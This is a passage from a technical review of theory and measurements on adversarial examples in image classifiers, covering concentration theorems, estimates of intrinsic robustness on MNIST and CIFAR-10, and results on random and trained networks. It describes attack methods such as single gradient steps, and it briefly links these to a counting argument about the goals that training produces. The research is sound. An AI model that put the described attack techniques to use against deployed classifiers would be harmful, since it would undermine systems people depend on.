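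The generator theorem assumes that the images of all classes together come from one concentrated source. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately. He requires the class distribution μ to satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ)),

for every other distribution ν that gives probability only where μ does. W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, for the cheapest way of moving it. KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much ν differs from μ. The constant σ plays the role of the natural noise level of the class.

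To see why this makes errors close, let ν be the class distribution restricted to the inputs the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate on the class is p, the relative entropy of ν with respect to the class distribution is ln(1/p). Moving the whole class onto its errors therefore takes a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)), so the average distance to the nearest error is also at most that. For an error rate of 1%, this bound is about 3σ. Dohmatob also shows that accuracy falls rapidly when inputs can be moved farther than this, to at most 1% at about 6σ.

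Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy the inequality, as does any distribution that a smooth generator produces from them. His theorem implies some form of the results for the two spheres, the cube and the generator, but with looser constants.

He goes further for the max norm and states that in ordinary flat space the required change to each feature is smaller by a factor of √n. This can't be true for every classifier. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which gives an error rate of 1%. An attacker has to move that coordinate by about 2.33 on average, however many other coordinates there are. Prescott and colleagues prove that for standard normal inputs, half-spaces like this error set are the slowest-growing sets in the max norm, and that they grow no faster there than in the Euclidean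 norm.

Dohmatob tested his prediction on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. As the budget grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then very quickly, as the theorem suggests. This is weak evidence, since a network that was fragile for another reason could show the same pattern.

### Attacks that aim at a chosen label

An attacker may want a specific wrong answer, such as "gibbon". The region with that label may be far smaller than half of the cube, so the cube theorem doesn't cover this case directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem to this case with the same two steps that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for small error sets.

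The results for targeted attacks assume that every label covers at least a volume V₀ of the cube, and that V₀ does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Expanding the target region by √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough to cover about half of the cube. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most e^(−πε²) of the cube. The density bound then limits the share of the source class that the attacker can't move to the chosen label.

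The extra distance is only 0.86 for a label that covers a tenth of the cube and 1.5 for one that covers a thousandth. The cube's diagonal grows with √n, so if the rest of the budget grows at the same rate, the extra distance becomes a negligible part of the total. In the paper's experiments, aiming at a chosen label also required only a little more distortion, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose.

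The assumption about V₀ may not hold, even for an accurate classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that, with m labels, the average region has volume 1/m, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair amount of space. But accuracy on photographs constrains the classifier only in the part of the cube where photographs are, and their measurements suggest that this part is exponentially small. A classifier could give nearly all of the static the same label and still be accurate. If the target region shrinks exponentially with n, the extra distance grows like √n, the same rate as the cube's diagonal.

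### Perfect classifiers and real mistakes

The theorems differ in whether they require the classifier to make errors:

| Theorem | Assumption about the inputs | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has limited peak density on the sphere or cube | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The inputs as a whole are concentrated | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator makes all images from normal codes | Yes |
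| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transportation inequality | No |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Limited peak density, and no label's region is too small | Yes |

The theorems marked "yes" also cover a perfect classifier. When a perfect classifier changes its answer, the new answer is correct, so the theorems show only that some inputs are close to a true class boundary. For an imperfect classifier, they don't distinguish correct changes of answer from mistakes.

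The theorems also apply to people, because people's judgements label every point in the cube, with "none of these" for the static. The usual reply, that small changes to a photograph don't change what it shows, therefore conflicts with the theorems' own assumptions. If people still recognise nearly every CIFAR-10 picture of a cat after any change of Euclidean length 1.74, the distance an attacker covers by changing every number by 8/255, then the cube theorem implies that the peak density of cat pictures is at least about 146,000 times the uniform density.

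Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that either small perturbations can fool people on any classification task, or no smooth generator with very long codes can produce the distribution of natural images. The second seems far more plausible for perturbations as small as those that fool networks.

Dohmatob's assumption avoids this conflict because each class can be concentrated on its own while the classes stay far apart, as on the two spheres. If the attacker must also stay among inputs of the original class, every adversarial example is a real mistake. This version best fits the puzzle about photographs, in which people are robust, the classes are well separated, and a classifier with rare errors is still vulnerable almost everywhere. It applies only if real image classes are concentrated, which is a separate question.

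*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a limit for two classes without using concentration. If an attacker can turn a picture from one class and a picture from the other into the same input, no classifier can be right about both. The largest share of the two classes that can be paired up this way therefore determines the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. The limit depends on how close the classes are, and it is zero when they are well separated.

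### Ways to escape the guarantees

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a classifier could avoid their bounds. The most important is very high density. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube, with each of the 3,072 numbers limited to half its range, its density is 2^3072. The cube theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points. Higher resolution can raise the density as well as the dimension, and in their example of enlarged digits the two effects cancel out.

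But high density doesn't prove that a classifier can be robust. If several classes shared the smaller cube, the theorem would apply inside it, with distances half as long, and most inputs would be vulnerable again. The peak density measures only how much of the large cube a class leaves empty, so it doesn't show how far the class is from its neighbours.

If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, their density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which gives the surface some thickness and makes the density finite, and then attacking the noisy images. But when the layer is thin and the space has many dimensions, the density may still be far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

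A classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube. The attacker could still push photographs into the "don't know" region, so the classifier would lose accuracy, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a wrong answer. The theorem about chosen labels also doesn't apply to such a classifier if its regions for real objects are small enough.

Shafahi and colleagues think that compressing images before classifying them could improve robustness by reducing the number of dimensions, as long as compression doesn't make the classes much denser or discard information the classifier needs. Dohmatob instead proposes changing what the attacker is allowed to do, since an attacker who can make any small change and submit unlimited queries is perhaps stronger than real attackers.

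Finally, the theorems prove that adversarial examples exist but give no practical method for finding them. Even if all the theorems applied, a classifier could be safe in practice because the examples were too hard to compute. So far this difficulty has offered little protection. Shafahi and colleagues describe how researchers broke a group of defences presented at one 2018 conference, including some that used compression or added randomness.

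## Whether real images satisfy the theorems' assumption

Some of the 2018 theorems assume that the inputs are concentrated, and others assume that no class is too dense. Researchers have tested both assumptions on real images, and both appear to fail at the sizes of change that attackers use.

A single region of images can refute concentration if it holds a few percent of the images and is far from most of the others. A classifier could in principle make all its mistakes in that region and be robust everywhere else. Most of the tests are searches for such a region.

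### An error set far from most handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues made the first search in their two-spheres paper, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They needed a region of errors that would contain about 1% of new digits as well as 1% of the collection. Labeling 1% of the existing images as errors wouldn't work, because a single image has practically no measure.

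Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a region among half-spaces. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, so all half-spaces with the same measure are equally far from the rest of the sphere, but digits vary much more in some directions than in others. They took the direction of greatest variation and placed the cut so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond it. The region beyond the cut also held about 1% of separate test digits, and the average distance from a test digit to the region was 6.59.

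An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest error was 1.3 away on average. A network trained on adversarial examples had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest error was about 5.0 away on average. The true distance for this second network is probably somewhat smaller, because attacks can miss the nearest error. So the ordinary network was far more vulnerable than its error rate required.

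These distances are also too large for the digits to fill the cube evenly. If they did, the average distance to any error set of about 1% would be at most about 1, by the inequality behind the cube theorem. Even the ordinary network's errors were farther away than that.

A half-space in a direction of low variation held only 0.01% of the digits, yet the digits were on average 0.084 away from it. So rare errors can be close to most digits or far from them, depending on the direction in which they lie.

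### Searching for error sets that grow slowly

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method for estimating the smallest expansion that any set of a given measure can have. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, and there are far too many sets to check, so they used sample images and a limited family of sets. For the max norm, each set in the family is everything outside some number of boxes.

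They reasoned that photographs form dense clusters, and that an error set touching a cluster will soon cover all of it when expanded. The errors should therefore lie outside the clusters. The search has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the densest part of the collection.
2. Group these images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
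3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set. Expanding it by ε is the same as shrinking every box by ε on each side.
4. Adjust how many images to keep until the error set has the required measure and the smallest expansion, then measure both on separate test images.

They proved that the smallest expansion within this family approaches the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. The practical search may still miss the set with the smallest expansion, which would make the data look more concentrated than they are. Apart from sampling error, the results are therefore upper limits on the risk that concentration forces on a classifier.

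On CIFAR-10, the leading robust classifier of the time misclassified 12.70% of unaltered pictures and 52.96% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set that held 14.22% of the pictures and grew to only 29.21% under the same budget. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the classifier's error rose from 1.20% to 10.70%, while the best set they found grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. Only the MNIST classifier therefore looked close to the limit.

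### A better search with half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues suspected that the boxes were a poor choice. They tested both methods on 30,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. With a budget of 1, a set holding half of the probability must grow to hold at least 84.13%. Their own method, which searches only half-spaces, found a set that grew to 84.18%. Every set found by the method with boxes grew to cover all the points.

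Half-spaces are convenient because their expansions are also half-spaces. In the max norm, the distance from an image x to the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 is

(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

for any image outside it. A slow-growing half-space therefore needs a direction w in which the images vary a lot compared with the sum of the absolute weights. Prescott and colleagues start from the main directions of variation in the data, try raising their entries to different powers, and keep the half-space with the smallest expansion.

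Average brightness is one such direction. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 can change a picture's average brightness by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Photographs differ in average brightness by much more than this, so if a classifier got only the brightest 5% of pictures wrong, an attacker could push relatively few others into that group.

The table gives the measure of the best error sets after expansion. Before expansion, their measure was about 1% for MNIST and 5–6% for the other two collections. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

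| Images | Budget (max norm) | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The new method raised the estimated intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. A classifier with a 5% error rate could reach at most 95%. On MNIST, the robust classifier's 10.70% had seemed close to the limit, but with the new method it no longer does. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

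However, this test is easy to pass in the max norm. Even if pictures filled the cube evenly, the set where the first number is above 0.95 would hold 5% of them and grow to only about 8% at a distance of 8/255. The test is harder in the Euclidean norm, where any set holding 5% of an evenly filled cube would grow to at least 79% at a distance of 0.98. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried the half-space approach of Gilmer and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at this distance, they found a set that grew from 5.3% to only 6.5%, which shows that photographs don't behave like evenly spread points.

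These results also count against Dohmatob's assumption that each class is concentrated separately. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a set holding 5% of all the pictures must hold at least 5% of at least one class. If every class were concentrated at this budget, expanding the set would cover nearly all of that class, or about 10% of all the pictures. The sets grew to only 6.3% or 6.5%, so at least some classes are not concentrated to this degree.

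### The best robust accuracy so far

Robust classifiers have improved since these measurements, but they remain well below the limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests them with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The attacks therefore lower its accuracy by about 18 percentage points, whereas the error set that Prescott and colleagues found grew by about one percentage point.

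That model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network's internal features after training. Defences of this kind sometimes fail against attacks designed for them. In a test on a smaller network, an adapted attack reduced accuracy more than the standard one, but a significant part of the gain remained.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures each and fitted curves to the results. Their best model, trained on a larger set, reached 73.71%. The curves level off near 90%, and the researchers estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for a model like their best one.

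### Why robust classifiers need localized data

The searches for error sets don't test the limit on density required by the cube theorem. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* two theorems relevant to that limit.

According to their first theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localized. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and assume that an attacker's changes keep them there. Let R be the region that a classifier gives some label, and S the part of R that has no differently labelled point within ε. Expanding S by ε must leave it inside R. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, a result about how volumes grow, then implies

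Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(ball)^(1/n) ≤ Vol(R)^(1/n).

The ball is at least as large as R, so Vol(S) is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ Vol(R), which is less than e^(−nε) Vol(R). With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, S fills less than one part in 10¹³ of R. If the classifier is robust on most members of a class, those members must all lie in S.

Localized classes can still overlap, so the second theorem also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose each class puts all but δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under attacks of size ε. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, after resolving any overlaps.

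Pal and colleagues illustrate this with an example on a sphere of radius 1, measuring distance along the surface. They choose a point P and place one class entirely within 0.1 of it. This class is denser towards P, so that a member's distance from P is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A plane that cuts the sphere along the circle at distance 0.1 from P separates the two classes perfectly.

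This classifier is robust in any number of dimensions. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator relative to P, much too far from the cut for the attacker to move it across. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues still holds, but it guarantees nothing about the first class, because that class's density has no upper bound.

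The two concentric spheres also satisfy both of Pal and colleagues' conditions, since they have no volume and lie apart. Yet any classifier with a noticeable error rate on them has errors near most points. Localization therefore shows that the theorems based on peak density don't apply, but it doesn't show this for the theorems based on concentration. Checking whether those apply to real images took separate measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

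### The argument from human robustness

People seem to recognise photographs despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues treat human vision as a robust classifier and conclude from their first theorem that natural images are probably localized. They also point to classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of some robustness on standard image collections. These classifiers support the same conclusion without relying on human vision.

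Human robustness is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled their best network and showed them to three members of the research team, who labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the curves for networks flatten out.

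The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what some of these small pictures show, but this accounts for only part of the network's errors.

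The attacks were designed to fool the network, and nobody can compute the worst change for human vision in the same way, so people may be less robust than these figures suggest. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small Euclidean changes to larger photographs fooled people, especially when the attacked network was robust.

A higher error rate weakens the argument. With ten equally common classes and a 10% error rate under attack, the theorem guarantees that at least one class puts 90% of its probability in a small region, but it guarantees nothing about any of the other nine individually.

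### How much of the cube image classes occupy

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly on three image collections: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30), and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB). For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the class's own main directions of variation. The localization rate is

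λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A rate of 0 would mean the box is as large as the cube. At a rate of 0.80, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is 0.45. In 3,072 dimensions, such a box fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

| Collection | 32 × 32 pixels | 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all images | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 2.27 |
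| Food-30, all images | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all images | 1.17 | 2.46 |

Most of the localization is common to all the images in a collection. This is consistent with the localization coming largely from features that nearly all pictures share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, rather than from differences between the classes.

The small volumes make the cube bound empty. A class that fits inside the box must have a peak density of at least e^(λn). If γ is the mean squared change per number, the probability that the cube theorem guarantees becomes

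1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

In thousands of dimensions, this is far below zero unless πγ is about as large as λ. For λ = 0.80, γ must be about 0.25. An attacker with that budget could turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, since this never changes a number by more than 0.5. For λ = 2.91, γ must be about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, which is enough to turn an all-black picture white. Real attacks typically need a γ of 0.0001 or less.

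A weakness of the researchers' volume estimates is that they depend partly on which image alterations the researchers chose. A box around fewer images than there are dimensions has zero volume, and VegSeed has only 300 images per class, against 27,648 dimensions at the highest resolution. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that the copies represent the true distribution.

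A class with barely more images than dimensions also looks thinner than it is, because by chance its images hardly vary in some directions. For independent, normally distributed data, this effect would add roughly 0.4 to the rate at 96 × 96 pixels, but only about 0.03 at 32 × 32. The copies are not independent, so the true effect could be larger. Some of the rise with resolution is therefore probably an artefact. The opposite error is also likely, since real images may occupy a region much smaller than the box.

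These doubts hardly affect the conclusion about the cube bound. For the bound to be informative about attacks with γ = 0.0001, the rate would have to be around 0.0003, and the smallest class average is more than 2,000 times that.

### Whether training could produce the permitted errors

Mahloujifar et al. and Prescott et al. both acknowledge that it might be impossible to learn a classifier that is wrong on every image in one of the error sets they found and right on all others. The sets show that the distribution of images permits such a classifier, but not that any training method could produce one.

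Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give an example where the permitted errors are implausible. Two classes form normally distributed clouds, with the true boundary halfway between them. The small error set that grows most slowly is a half-space on the side of one cloud farthest from the boundary. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, because all their neighbours belong to the same class. A trained classifier would be more likely to make mistakes near the boundary.

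This reply weakens the hope that much more robust classifiers are achievable, but it doesn't show that concentration alone explains adversarial examples. The 2018 theorems were appealing because vulnerability followed from the error rate alone, for every classifier. If vulnerability depends on which errors training produces, the explanation must also involve the training or the labels.

Zhang and Evans tried to include the labels by using CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. A score of 0 means everyone agreed with the official label, and a score of 1 means another label was equally popular. The average was below 0.1 over all the images and between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust models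 got wrong.

They then repeated the search for slow-growing error sets, accepting only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of 8% on unaltered pictures, the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%, having lost 26 points to attacks. Concentration alone accounted for about 2 of those points, and the uncertainty requirement accounted for about 8 more.

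The 82% limit is an estimate, and a better search could raise it by finding a set that grows more slowly. Average uncertainty is only one way in which real errors differ from arbitrary sets, and adding other realistic requirements could lower the limit. The current best model reaches 75.28%, more than halfway from 66% to 82%, but its lower error rate on unaltered pictures should also make its limit somewhat higher.

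## Counting over networks with random weights

The theorems covered so far count inputs to a fixed classifier. Another group, published from 2020 onwards, fixes an input, draws a network's weights at random, and shows that most of the resulting networks change their answer after a small change to the input. These theorems assume almost nothing about how images are distributed, so the measurements on photographs aren't evidence against them. They are also closer in form to the counting argument about goals, which counts the systems that training could produce.

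### A random linear function

The simplest network multiplies each of the d numbers in an input x by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the output, f(x) = w·x, is the label the network gives the input. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which gives w a length of about 1. Suppose also that the input has length √d, as it would if its entries had a typical size of 1. The output is then a standard normal variable for every such input.

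The shortest way to change the sign is to move x along w, in the direction that brings the output towards zero. The distance needed is |f(x)| divided by the length of w, and it averages about 0.8. An input with 3,072 numbers, like a CIFAR-10 picture, has length √d, or about 55, so the attacker changes the input by about 1.4% of its length. Changing every number by about 0.018, each in the right direction, would also change the sign. Goodfellow and colleagues described this adding-up effect in 2014.

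The geometry is the same as on the sphere, and the inputs with zero output form an equator at right angles to w. Only the angle between w and x matters, so drawing w at random for a fixed x gives the same distribution of distances to the equator as drawing x at random for a fixed w. The same calculation therefore supports claims about both most inputs and most networks.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that for most random linear functions, no change much smaller than ‖x‖/√d can flip the sign, where ‖x‖ is the input's length. In the example above, a change of length 0.1 can flip the sign for only about 8% of weight vectors.

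### Networks with several layers

Real networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear argument still works if the output at x is not much larger than 1 and the gradient (the rates at which the output changes with each input number) stays large and nearly constant around x. The theorems prove that these conditions hold, and differ mainly in which networks they cover.

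Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. In a random layer with far more inputs than outputs, changing the inputs can move the outputs in any direction, even after ReLU has set many of the inputs to zero. The gradient therefore can't become very small near x, and following it changes the sign of the network's output within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

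This holds for any fixed input and most weights. Daniely and Schacham extend it to most inputs from any distribution. If, for each input, at most 1% of networks are safe, then at most 1% of network-input pairs are safe, so at most 10% of networks are safe on more than 10% of the inputs. Unlike the theorems about every classifier, this result applies even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

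Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example for a two-layer network with random weights. Changing the input by much less than its own length barely changes the gradient, so over that range the network behaves like a linear function. They regard this as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 explanation. In the ReLU case, a single direction that depends only on the weights works for different inputs.

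With smooth activations, the hidden layer can have any width well below an exponential function of d. With ReLU, it must have more than about d·(ln d)² units but fewer than about e^(d^0.24). If the constants in the precise conditions were all 1, no width would satisfy them unless inputs had more than two million numbers.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that one gradient step also produces adversarial examples in random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The minimum width depends on a power of the logarithm of the greatest width, and the exponent in their proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No network that anyone could build satisfies that condition, so the theorem only describes what happens as networks grow without limit. Bubeck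 and colleagues did, however, find the same effect in experiments with multi-layer networks.

Depth must also be limited. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples but gives almost every input the same label.

The upper limits on width raised the possibility that extremely wide networks were more robust. In *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, Montanari and Wu (2023) ruled this out for random weights. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x, and it works for a broad class of activation functions. It also covers the infinitely wide limit, in which a random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly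 normal.

### Rotations and convolutional networks

Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Amit Daniely covered random networks of this kind in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. His proof again uses concentration of measure, this time on the set of all rotations of a d-dimensional space.

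An input here has d numbers, or channels, at each position. Consider all the copies of the input made by applying the same rotation to the channels at every position. Rotation does not change the distribution of the random first-layer weights, so the network's output on the original has the same distribution as its output on a randomly chosen copy. Suppose the activation functions are odd, meaning that negating their input negates their output. Negating a copy then negates the network's output, and for even d the negated copy is also one of the rotated copies. At least half of the copies therefore have an output of zero or more, and at least half have an output of zero or less. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every copy is close to some copy in each of these two groups.

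With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output is zero or some change to the input x of size at most τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) flips the output's sign. For typical inputs, a much smaller change is enough. The network after the first layer can have any width, depth or layout, as long as its activations are odd functions. A similar theorem for ReLU requires a fixed depth and enough channels.

In this bound, d is the number of channels, and a colour photograph has only three. A probability of 99% requires τ to be 13, so in the worst case the bound allows a change longer than the input itself unless there are more than 170 channels.

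In Daniely and Mehalel's result, the distance instead shrinks as the total number of values in the input grows. One gradient step changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95%. They assume smooth activations, a fixed depth and layers that don't widen too quickly. The number of channels must still grow with the logarithm of the number of positions.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Attack |
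|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, layers that narrow sharply | Follows the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, limited width | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no extremely narrow layer | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | General activations, no upper limit on width | One gradient step |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* | Convolutional, odd activations or ReLU | None given |
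| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations, fixed depth | One gradient step |

### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights has not learned anything, so its labels are neither right nor wrong. These theorems use the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example. They could explain the mistakes of real classifiers only if they also held for trained networks, which are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible networks.

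A property that holds for most weights may fail for all the weights that fit the training data. Suppose a random network labels all m training images from two classes correctly with probability 2^(−m), as if it guessed each label by coin toss. The theorem is then sure to apply to most of the networks that fit only if its share of exceptions is much smaller than 2^(−m). The result of Bubeck and colleagues for smooth activations guarantees such a small share only when m is at most about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10, while real training sets have thousands of images.

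Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks. They scaled handwritten digits to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 examples, they found an adversarial example within a few units. That is roughly the scale the theorem suggests, but other explanations of vulnerability also predict small distances.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied the training of two-layer ReLU networks on inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network exists for such data. Each of its hidden units responds to a single training example, and fooling it requires changing an input by an amount proportional to √d. But they proved that gradient descent with very small steps, once it fits the data, converges to networks that much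 smaller changes can fool.

The same change works for every training example. It is the sum of all m training inputs, with a minus sign for those in the negative class, divided by roughly m. Subtracting it from a positive example moves that example slightly away from every positive example and towards every negative one, and these small effects add up to change the label. The sum of m perpendicular vectors of length √d has length √(md), so dividing by roughly m gives a change only about √(d/m) long.

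With 3,072 dimensions, the theorem allows at most about a thousand training examples if they are exactly at right angles to each other, but fewer than ten if they are random points on a sphere. Vardi and colleagues also tried the same change with much larger training sets, and it still altered almost all the labels.

This result doesn't depend on how many robust networks there are, so counting them would not reveal it. Training moves towards the non-robust ones because it favours separating the classes with small weights, which conflicts with robustness in these networks.

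Random weights do explain part of the vulnerability in a setting that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analysed in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. In this setting, all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to the first layer's weights, so the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting values. The network therefore stays sensitive to changes in directions where the training data never vary.

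If half of the hidden units respond to an input and the data leave half of the dimensions unused, the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least about 0.35, however wide the network is. A long gradient suggests that a small change will alter the label but doesn't prove it. The full proof that a small change is enough requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. About 216 dimensions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10 pictures. Even if the pictures lay exactly in those dimensions, the proof would cover networks with at most eight hidden units.

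This explanation can be tested, because if leftover random weights cause the sensitivity, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, make these networks more robust in the unused directions. Their experiments suggest that this may extend to deeper networks.

### Counting functions and measuring weights

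Training selects networks that fit the data, so a counting argument about trained networks must be based on what most networks that fit the data are like, and that depends on what one counts.

Suppose a network has fitted its training images and must now label 100 test images, each in one of two classes. All 2^100 possible lists of labels are compatible with the training data. If each list counts equally, fewer than 2 in 10¹⁷ have at least 90 correct labels, so a typical function that fits the training data does no better than chance on the test images. Real networks do far better, and the overfitting objection to the counting argument about goals starts from this fact.

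Measuring the volume of weights gives a different answer, because many weight settings can produce the same function. Let p be the share of all weight settings that compute the right function. A setting with an error rate above ε fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). On average over training sets, the share of fitting settings that are this bad is therefore at most

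e^(−εn) / p.

Even if only one setting of the weights in 10¹⁰⁰ computes the right function, nearly all the settings that fit 10,000 examples are at least 97% accurate. Here, a counting argument over weights supports the conclusion that most networks that fit the examples generalise to new inputs.

This argument needs p to be large enough. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows why p can be large enough when a small network can explain the data. A large network can contain the small one without the small one taking input from the other units. In each layer, only the connections leading into the small network need particular values, and the remaining weights can be almost anything. If the small network is 10 units wide and the large one is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, roughly 100,000 of the large network's 9 million or so weights need particular values.

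Their theorem concerns a network drawn uniformly from all networks with bounded weights that fit the data. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. When weights are continuous, any exact setting of them has zero volume, so the proof also shows that small deviations from the required weights barely affect the output.

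Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the error bound is about that share times the width W, so at a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative even if only 1% of labels are wrong.

### Whether random fitting networks behave like trained ones

The volume argument describes networks drawn at random, but real networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on small batches of data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several tasks and counted how often each list of test answers appeared. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the same training data would produce each list.

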